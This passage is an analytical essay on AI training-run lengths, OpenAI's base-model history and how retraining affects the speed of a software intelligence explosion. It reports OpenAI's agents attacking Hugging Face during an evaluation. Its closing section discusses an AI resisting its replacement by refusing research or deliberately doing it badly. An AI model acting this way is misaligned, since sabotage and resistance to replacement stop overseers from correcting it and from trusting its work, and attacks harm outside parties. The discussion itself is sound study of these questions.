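| GPT-6 Astra | About six months | July 2026 | September 2026 |

The first two rows cover older runs, but the evidence for them is better. Transformer takes the length of GPT-4's run from leaked data that the research firm SemiAnalysis analysed. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI based its estimate on the likely size of the cluster, 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the likely start and end of the run. That run would have cost about $370 million if it used 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour. The dates for GPT-6 Astra are Thompson's own and unconfirmed, and they cover only pretraining.

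The time between the end of pretraining and release seems to have shortened from about seven months to one or two. That interval includes post-training and commercial decisions about when to release, as well as testing, so a shorter interval does not necessarily mean less testing. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners and brought in outside testers.

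Safety work can also interrupt training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks and held back a large reinforcement-learning run until 28 August 2026. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Keeping an old base model would not have avoided delays like these, because the runs OpenAI held back were reinforcement learning, which a reused base also needs.

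### The longest sensible run

Final training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 of the largest language models. One economic reason to expect this growth to stop is that a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods, and may overtake one that started earlier.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a calculation. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and needs a model by a fixed date. An early start gives the run more time, while a late start makes each day of training more productive. If productivity grows at a continuous rate of g a year, a run of L years that ends on the chosen date delivers effective compute in proportion to

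L × e^(−g × L)

which is largest when

L = 1 / g

This is because postponing the start by one day makes all the remaining training more productive by a fraction g/365 but removes one day from a run of 365 × L days. The gain and the loss are equal when L is 1/g. If the run is longer than that, the developer does better by waiting.

The answer depends on what improves during the wait. Sevilla and colleagues used these rates:

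| What improves | Rate per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and training methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, training methods and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

In a case added in 2026, the developer also buys new chips during the run as its budget grows. This gives it less reason to delay the run until it has a bigger budget, so the longest sensible run rises from 6.5 months to 10.2 months.

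The rate for training methods came from a 2020 study of image recognition, and Sevilla and colleagues called it their biggest uncertainty. Epoch AI has since repeated the calculation with newer estimates, in which methods improve threefold a year and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year. The natural logarithms of those rates, 1.10 and 0.30, add up to a g of 1.40, which gives a limit of 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. On current trends, the largest runs would reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

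The limit is soft. With g at 1.40, the formula implies that a run of either 6 or 12 months gets about 94% of the effective compute of a run of the best length, while a 3-month run gets 67% and a 2-year run gets 46%. A developer with another reason to finish in six months would therefore lose only about 6% of the effective compute.

Developers have several reasons to keep runs short. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a company unsure about future progress will not want to commit its chips for long. Large runs also break down. In 2022 Meta reported that it could not keep a cluster of 128 machines training for more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair. A company that rents a small part of a cloud provider's chips can instead wait until near its deadline and then train briefly on many more of them.

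The calculation also assumes that a run keeps the methods it started with. A LessWrong commenter on *The longest training run* objected that developers regularly save their weights and can resume from them with an improved algorithm, so they keep part of the training when they upgrade.

Suppose a run could adopt every new method as soon as it appeared, and only the chips stayed fixed. Extending the same calculation to that case gives

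L = log(1 + s / h) / s

where s is the rate for training methods and h the rate for chips. With Epoch's newer estimates, the limit becomes about 17 months, roughly double. Real runs fall somewhere between 8.6 and 17 months on this reasoning, because a developer can change the training text midway but cannot easily change the tokenizer. Saturation would bring the figure down again, since it makes the later months of a long run worth less. The more of each advance that old weights can absorb, the longer it makes sense to keep training them.

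### OpenAI's base models since GPT-4o

A developer may release a new model every few months but pretrain one less often. OpenAI's releases are the best-studied example, although the company has confirmed little about which of them share a base model.

The clearest statement is about GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud. On 2 April 2026, three weeks before its release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "a new base, as a new pre-train" and said it contained about two years' worth of research. Thompson quotes the remark. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* cites no source for the claim in its title. Brockman's remark supports the claim of a new base model, but doesn't establish when OpenAI had last trained one.

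SemiAnalysis describes an even longer gap, according to *刚刚，OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In its account, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and then went almost two years without a successful full-scale pretraining run that produced a model it could deploy widely as its main one. GPT-4.5 was a new base model but did not take on that role. SemiAnalysis holds that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all drew on base models from the time of GPT-4o and improved mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. OpenAI has never confirmed this account.

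AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, another outside analysis, reached different conclusions. Published before GPT-5, it concluded that GPT-4.1 was a new base model and that the o3 released in April 2025 came from it, whereas the version OpenAI had demonstrated in December 2024 came from GPT-4o. The group inferred this from the models' training cutoff dates and prices. A base model knows nothing about events after its training text ends, so two models with different cutoff dates probably have different bases. Models with similar prices are probably similar in size.

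The table combines these accounts with Thompson's release dates.

| Model | Release | Likely base model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | New |
| o1 | September 2024 | GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | New and larger |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | New and cheaper, according to AI Futures Project |
| o3 | April 2025 | GPT-4.1 according to AI Futures Project; one from the time of GPT-4o according to SemiAnalysis |
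| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GPT-4.5 or a new model of its size in AI Futures Project's forecast; one from the time of GPT-4o according to SemiAnalysis |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | November 2025 to March 2026 | An older one, if The Next Web is right |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | New, according to Brockman |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | New, if Thompson's dates are right |

The forecast that GPT-5 would be a post-trained GPT-4.5 was probably wrong. Such a model would have used more total training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch later estimated that GPT-5 used less. The disagreement over o3 may be partly about terminology, since GPT-4.1 could be a new base model without being the kind of full-scale run that SemiAnalysis had in mind.

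凤凰网 relays a December 2025 report by The Information that OpenAI had pretrained a model called Garlic with fixes for problems in earlier runs, and that the company's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff that some of the main problems were solved. The article suggests that OpenAI used Garlic to test the fixes. If OpenAI also released Garlic under one of the GPT-5 names, GPT-5.5 was not the first new base model after GPT-4.5.

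The origin of GPT-6 Astra is just as unclear. Thompson identifies the model with Doug, the codename of a much larger pretraining project that SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026. 凤凰网 reports an anonymous X user's claim that Doug and GPT-6 are different models. These accounts contradict each other, so the pretraining dates for Astra may be wrong.

From August 2025 to April 2026, OpenAI released a new GPT-5 model about every seven weeks. That interval is shorter than any of the estimated pretraining runs, but it does not prove that OpenAI reused a base model, because a company with enough chips can train the next base while it releases updates of the last one. The Next Web's account of the lineage implies a gap of about 14 months between new bases, while SemiAnalysis's implies nearly two years between bases that OpenAI used widely.

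### Open models and recent releases

Developers of open models publish more about where their weights come from. DeepSeek reused existing base models for R1-Zero, R1 and V3.2. Its use of the Muon optimizer in pretraining DeepSeek-V4 suggests a new pretraining run but does not prove one. Zhipu clearly started a new run between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, because GLM-5 is larger but has fewer layers, and stacking would have added layers.

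It is harder to tell which of the most recent commercial releases came from new pretraining runs. TecAdmin lists eight models from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November 2026, without identifying their base models. Separately named models can share a pretraining run. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Fable 5.2's knowledge runs to June 2026, five months before its release, so Anthropic probably did some large-scale training on new text this year, though it could have done so by continuing to train an older base model. People use the term "new base model" loosely, and AI Futures Project would apply it even in that case.

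These companies usually seem to make several releases from one base and then train a new one from scratch. It is hard to tell from this pattern whether they chose well. GPT-5's smaller base may have been the best technical choice, or just the one OpenAI could finish in time. OpenAI did not publish a second GPT-5, trained from scratch with the same budget, for comparison. Its Dota 2 project is unusual because OpenAI ran both the old network and the new one and reported the result.

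Outsiders can at least run such comparisons on small models. On 2 December 2026 the OpenEuroLLM consortium announced Prelude 9B, a base model with about nine billion weights. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026), the release includes the training code, the logs, saved weights from earlier in the run and the data for the main phase of training. Researchers could resume training from several sets of saved weights with a newer method, train another copy from random weights, and measure how much the earlier training helped.

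## How retraining affects the speed of AI-driven AI progress

The retraining objection is that training runs would repeatedly delay a software intelligence explosion. If each round of improvement needs its own run, and a run takes months, then AI systems can't improve faster than the runs allow, no matter how quickly they come up with ideas.

Tom Davidson answers this objection in the Forethought note of March 2025, which he describes as rough and tentative. He concludes that retraining would slow an explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating. In one of his two calculations, acceleration takes about 20% longer, and in the other, the whole explosion takes about three times as long.

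### One more doubling

Davidson counts software as having doubled when developers can get the same result with half the compute. N is the number of doublings it takes for the pace of software progress to double, so a low N means rapid acceleration. Davidson roughly estimates that N is 5, but thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

If retraining took no time, each round would have a single step, improving the software, and after N doublings that step would take half as long. With retraining, each round has a research step followed by a training run, and the round takes half as long only if both steps do. The N doublings take care of the research. They don't shorten the run, because the developer has used them to train more capable models over the same number of days. To halve the run, the developer has to use one further doubling for speed instead of capability. So

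doublings needed with retraining = N + 1

| N | Doublings needed with retraining | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 10% |
| 5 | 6 | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 100% |

Retraining therefore matters most in the most explosive scenarios.

The derivation assumes that research stops while a model trains. This overstates the delay, because the old model can keep working on the next set of improvements. The derivation also assumes that developers can keep shortening runs by spreading the work over more chips. There must be some limit to this, because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

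Suppose that N is 5 and that a new model takes 12 months of research and 3 months of training, which fits Davidson's estimate of one to two years between frontier models. The table compares a company that can keep shortening its runs with one that can't:

| Research time | Full round if the run shortens too | Full round if the run stays at 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 months | 15 months |
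| 6 months | 7.5 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 3.8 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 months | 1.9 months | 4.5 months |

Each new row takes 6 doublings for the company that shortens its training runs and 5 for the company with fixed runs. The difference is small at first, but a company with fixed runs cannot complete a round in less than 3 months, even if its research takes no time.

### The spreadsheet model

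Davidson's other calculation begins on the day a company finishes training an AI that can do all of the company's AI research. The training run took 100 days and 10²⁹ FLOP. The company then splits the same computing power evenly between research and further training of the AI. The AI's research productivity rises in proportion to its total effective training compute.

A second spreadsheet leaves out retraining, so every software improvement takes effect immediately. Davidson runs both until software reaches infinity, which is a convenient end point, though real progress would reach some limit first. Software can go through infinitely many doublings in a finite time because each one is faster than the last. If N is 3, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before. Starting from 1.2 months, the times are 1.2, 0.95, 0.76 and so on, which add up to a little under 6 months, compared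 with 5 in Davidson's spreadsheet.

| N | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, 100-day initial run | Months with retraining, 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion last a little over three times as long with a 100-day initial run, and two to two and a half times as long with a 30-day one. Under the N + 1 rule, the increase would have been only a third at N = 3.

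Davidson attributes the gap to the calculations' different starting points. The rule describes a gradual speed-up in which developers keep shortening their training runs, so the runs are already short when AI takes over the research. In the spreadsheet, automation arrives suddenly. Software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025, but the company still has a model that took 100 days to train, and new training adds little to that total for the first two months. The 30-day results are closer to the rule, which fits this explanation.

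The spreadsheets probably understate the difference in one respect. In both, an AI workforce that stayed at its first-day size would take 35 days to double the software. But a company that didn't need to retrain could put all its chips into research instead of half, so it should start out faster.

Davidson's text and his table also disagree about the early growth. He writes that effective training compute has grown 100-fold by day 200, while the table puts it at 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a 13-fold increase. His assumptions for N = 3 amount to two equations:

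daily change in R = E / 60

daily change in E = 0.005 × R^1.5

E is total effective training compute and R is cumulative research, and both start at 1. The 60 is the number of days the initial workforce would take to double R. The 0.005 is half of one day's share of a 100-day run, and the exponent is N / (N − 1). Solving the equations gives an E of 1.6 on day 60, 2.5 on day 100 and 13 on day 200, as in the table. E doesn't reach 100 until about day 285. It becomes infinite after about 15 months, close to Davidson's 16, so the mistake is only in the text and doesn't affect his conclusions.

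The 100-day starting point may now be too short. If GPT-6 Astra's pretraining took six months, as reported, and the first fully automated researcher takes as long to train, the same equations give about 19 months instead of 15.

### Continued training or a new start

Davidson calls this the model with retraining, but it adds new training to the original 10²⁹ FLOP and never starts again from random weights. The 16 months therefore apply to a company that continues to train one set of weights. That figure also assumes that old and new training add up and that the old weights can use every advance, and both assumptions often fail.

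Liew and Kato's finding that reused models saturate suggests that real progress by this route would be slower. The value of the original run matters less over time, falling from 40% of the total on day 100 to about 8% on day 200. But most of the later training would go into weights that had already been trained for a long time, so saturation could remain a problem.

Ege Erdil built a version of the spreadsheet in which every new model is trained from scratch. Davidson links to it but doesn't report how long the explosion takes in that version.

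By Davidson's own numbers, progress should take longer if the company retrains. He estimates that by day 60, each FLOP of training does as much as four did at the start. Training the original model on half of the company's chips would have taken 200 days, so with the new methods it takes 50. A company that starts a new model on day 60 therefore matches the original on day 110. A company that continues training its existing model has already multiplied its effective training compute by 2.5 by day 100.

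The two equations above give a rough estimate of the total delay. Suppose a company always trains from scratch, keeps each run's methods fixed until the run ends, and chooses the best length for each run. At N = 3, it would take roughly twice as long as the company that continues training, or about 30 months. This comparison favors continued training, because it leaves out saturation and because a real developer training from scratch could update some methods during a run. A company that updated its old model while a new one trained would probably finish between the two.

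### If runs stop getting shorter

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines what happens when part of the loop takes a fixed amount of time. He uses "generation time" to mean the time needed to go around the loop once. If it can't fall below three months, at most four generations fit in a year. Even if each is a huge improvement on the last, four finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. For software to reach infinity on a particular date, as in Davidson's spreadsheets, the generation time has to shrink rapidly towards zero.

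Growth can still be extremely fast without reaching infinity. Ord gives the example of a capability A that grows at a rate of A × log A. If A starts at 10, it is about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. The fact that A never becomes infinite would make little practical difference to people living through this growth.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result for a model of AI research with a fixed delay D between finding an improvement and using it. Any delay, however short, prevents infinite growth. Far into the process, the logarithm of capability is multiplied by r every D months, where r is the number of software doublings from each doubling of research. With their illustrative value of 1.386 for r and a delay of three months, the logarithm is multiplied by about 3.7 in a year. At that rate, an AI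 a thousand times better than at the start would be more than a hundred billion times better a year later. No real system would follow the curve that far, but a three-month delay alone does not make progress slow.

The delay does limit how quickly a gain can build on itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out this limit using a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

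reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The length of the cycle isn't in the formula, so longer training runs don't determine whether progress feeds on itself. They determine how fast it can do so. Even with unlimited research effort, an extra gain can't grow faster than

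maximum growth rate = log(reproduction number) / delay

If the reproduction number is 2 and the delay is three months, an extra gain can double at most once every three months. More chips and researchers can bring a company closer to that limit but can't raise it unless they shorten the delay.

The formulas can also be used to compare updating an old model with training a new one. Suppose a / σ is 2. A new model can use 90% of the gain but takes three months, so its reproduction number is 1.8 and its maximum growth rate is about 20% a month. An update of the old model takes one month but can use only 60% of the gain, so its reproduction number is 1.2 and its maximum growth rate is about 18% a month. With these invented numbers, the two routes are almost equally fast.

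But if updates to the old model pass on less than half of each gain, the reproduction number falls below 1, and the gains fade however quickly the updates arrive. The company would then do better to wait for a new model.

### Progress without waiting for a run

Davidson's retraining model leaves out improvements to prompts, tools, serving software and post-training, which don't have to wait for pretraining. He thinks that if these gains were large enough, an intelligence explosion could happen in under ten months even if pretraining still took three months.

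Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat the efficiency of running models as a separate feedback loop. If AI systems doing research find a way to run twice as many copies of themselves on the same chips, the number of AI researchers looking for the next improvement doubles immediately. They expect AI to be especially useful for this work because the results are quick to check. A program can time a piece of serving code in seconds, while testing a new architecture requires a training run.

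But such gains shrink as chips approach full use. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to produce growth spurts like this, in which progress speeds up on one part of the problem and then stalls because another part becomes the bottleneck.

In an experiment by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but the agents made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This suggests that running more copies of the same agent may soon bring little benefit. However, the agents' results came from a single run on one task, and a more capable model might keep making progress for longer.

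Retraining also has an advantage over teaching people. A company has to teach a new field to each of its human researchers, but once a training run finishes, an AI company can replace every running copy of the old model with the new one on the same day. If the company runs 100,000 copies and the new model is twice as productive, all 100,000 become twice as productive at once. The wait for a run is therefore a poor guide to how much progress it can bring.

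### Whether the loop is strong enough

All these calculations suppose that AI-driven progress would accelerate if training took no time. Cunningham and colleagues tested that assumption. In their model, AI progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if

return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the first factor at 1 because training efficiency and total research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A model gains about 6.5 points on this index when its training compute is multiplied by 2.7, and they assume that an equal gain in training efficiency from better algorithms has the same effect. The condition is then met if one extra point raises research effort by more than 1 / 6.5, or 15%. One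 point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores higher.

Available evidence suggests a smaller effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have reported working about four times as fast with a recent Claude model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

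Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true effect even further below the threshold. But they also think the effect of each point is growing. Two of them say in a note published by METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In this model, better algorithms raise capability immediately, with no training delay. If Burtsev is right, adding a delay wouldn't change the 15% threshold, but relying on old weights could, because the 6.5 points come from comparing AI models that each got the full benefit of their training compute. If an existing AI model could use only half the benefit of new algorithms, the figure would fall to 3.25 points and the threshold would rise to 31%.

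A shortage of chips could also weaken the loop, and training runs would worsen the shortage by using chips that researchers need for experiments. The size of the effect depends on how far extra AI researchers can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two models. In one, researchers can substitute for computing power. The other assumes that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest current AI models. In that model, researchers and computing power are complements, so adding researchers without adding chips soon achieves little. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

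The dependence of algorithms on scale may be a greater obstacle. If new algorithms help large runs most, as Gundlach and colleagues found for past ones, they will be worth less to a company whose training compute has stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, further improvements do nothing until the company gets more chips.

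Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that this could "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. In the scenario it considers, algorithms improve half as fast when training compute stays the same, which halves r, the number of software doublings from each doubling of research. An explosion needs an r above 1. Davidson's central estimate of N = 5 corresponds to an r of 1.25, which would fall to about 0.63. Progress would still accelerate only if N were below 2, the low end of his range.

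Cunningham and colleagues suggest that progress might come to depend less on large runs. Researchers may have found so many advances for large runs because their employers kept buying more chips. If employers stopped buying more, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

Over a longer period, economic growth from AI could also pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback loop. In its simulation, fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, leads to infinite growth within six years. A training run of a few months makes little difference on that timescale.

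### Data for each new generation

A successor built on new ideas may also need training material that doesn't exist yet. Forethought's 2026 analysis discusses two versions of this problem.

It calls one the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the Transformer because they have read a huge number of articles and tutorials about it and programs that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, the next model will have nothing comparable to read. A few papers written by the AI won't be enough, because current models need far more examples than people do. The company would have to generate many varied examples, or find a way to train models on fewer, before its new model could work with the new technique as well as the old model worked with Transformers.

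The other version concerns the quality of training data, which developers have improved partly by filtering out poor text and partly by paying experts for good examples. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist, which takes more computation.

Forethought expects both problems to slow an explosion but not to stop it from accelerating, because they make every stage harder by about the same proportion. Suppose successive generations would have taken 10 months, 8 months, 6.4 months and so on, totaling 50 months. If data problems make each one take 50% longer, they take 15, 12 and 9.6 months and so on, totaling 75 months, but each generation still takes less time than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

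Critics quoted in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* expect a much longer delay. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that AI research depends on many skills that people learn from experience and never write down, such as running enormous computer clusters or judging which experiments are worth doing. He thinks that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and described their work, collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and further attempts would take longer still. He expects such problems to lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

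Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice tasks that AI companies use for reinforcement learning. He reports that this work already depends on a small number of human experts, and that rushing it produces "slop".

The disagreement is about whether these delays shrink as AI improves. Forethought's argument works if preparing data takes a constant proportion of each generation, because preparation time then falls as generations get shorter. But recording people at work for four months takes just as long however capable the AI is, so it would set a minimum generation time, as would a training run that wasn't shortened.

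Forethought argues that an AI company can watch its own AI systems do AI research, see where they fail, and create training tasks for those weaknesses without waiting for anyone outside the company. This seems convincing for programming and small experiments, where a computer can check the results. It is less convincing for decisions about large training runs, because a company makes only a few such decisions a year and waits months to learn the result.

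### Whether an AI would want a successor

The calculations so far also assume that an AI capable of improving AI would be willing to do it. Salib, a law professor, questions this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He points out that people have a strong reason not to build AI systems more capable than themselves, since nobody knows how to make sure such systems share their makers' goals. An AI with goals of its own would be in the same position. Unless it had solved that problem, any more capable AI it built might become a powerful competitor.

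The argument seems to apply most clearly to training from scratch. An AI might prefer to have its own weights trained further, hoping to keep its goals. Salib replies that this is just as risky. If training changed the AI's goals, it would then want to protect the new ones. The AI might try to stop training just before its goals changed, but it would need to understand its own weights well enough to predict the change.

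The opposing view is that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs that become able to improve themselves probably will. This doesn't fully answer Salib, because becoming smarter helps an AI achieve its present goals only if it keeps them. But an AI might accept the risk of losing them if it expected a rival to go ahead anyway, much as AI companies accept risks now.

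An AI that shared Salib's worry would also have a reason to prefer improvements that need no retraining, which leave its weights unchanged and are the quickest to use. Faster serving software, for example, would let it run more copies with the same goals.

For now, AI companies decide when to start a training run, and they don't need the current model's agreement. A model that objected to being replaced would have to refuse to do the research or do it badly on purpose. That could slow the research, particularly if the company relied on the model for nearly all of it and couldn't easily check the results. The company could still train a successor with the methods it already had.
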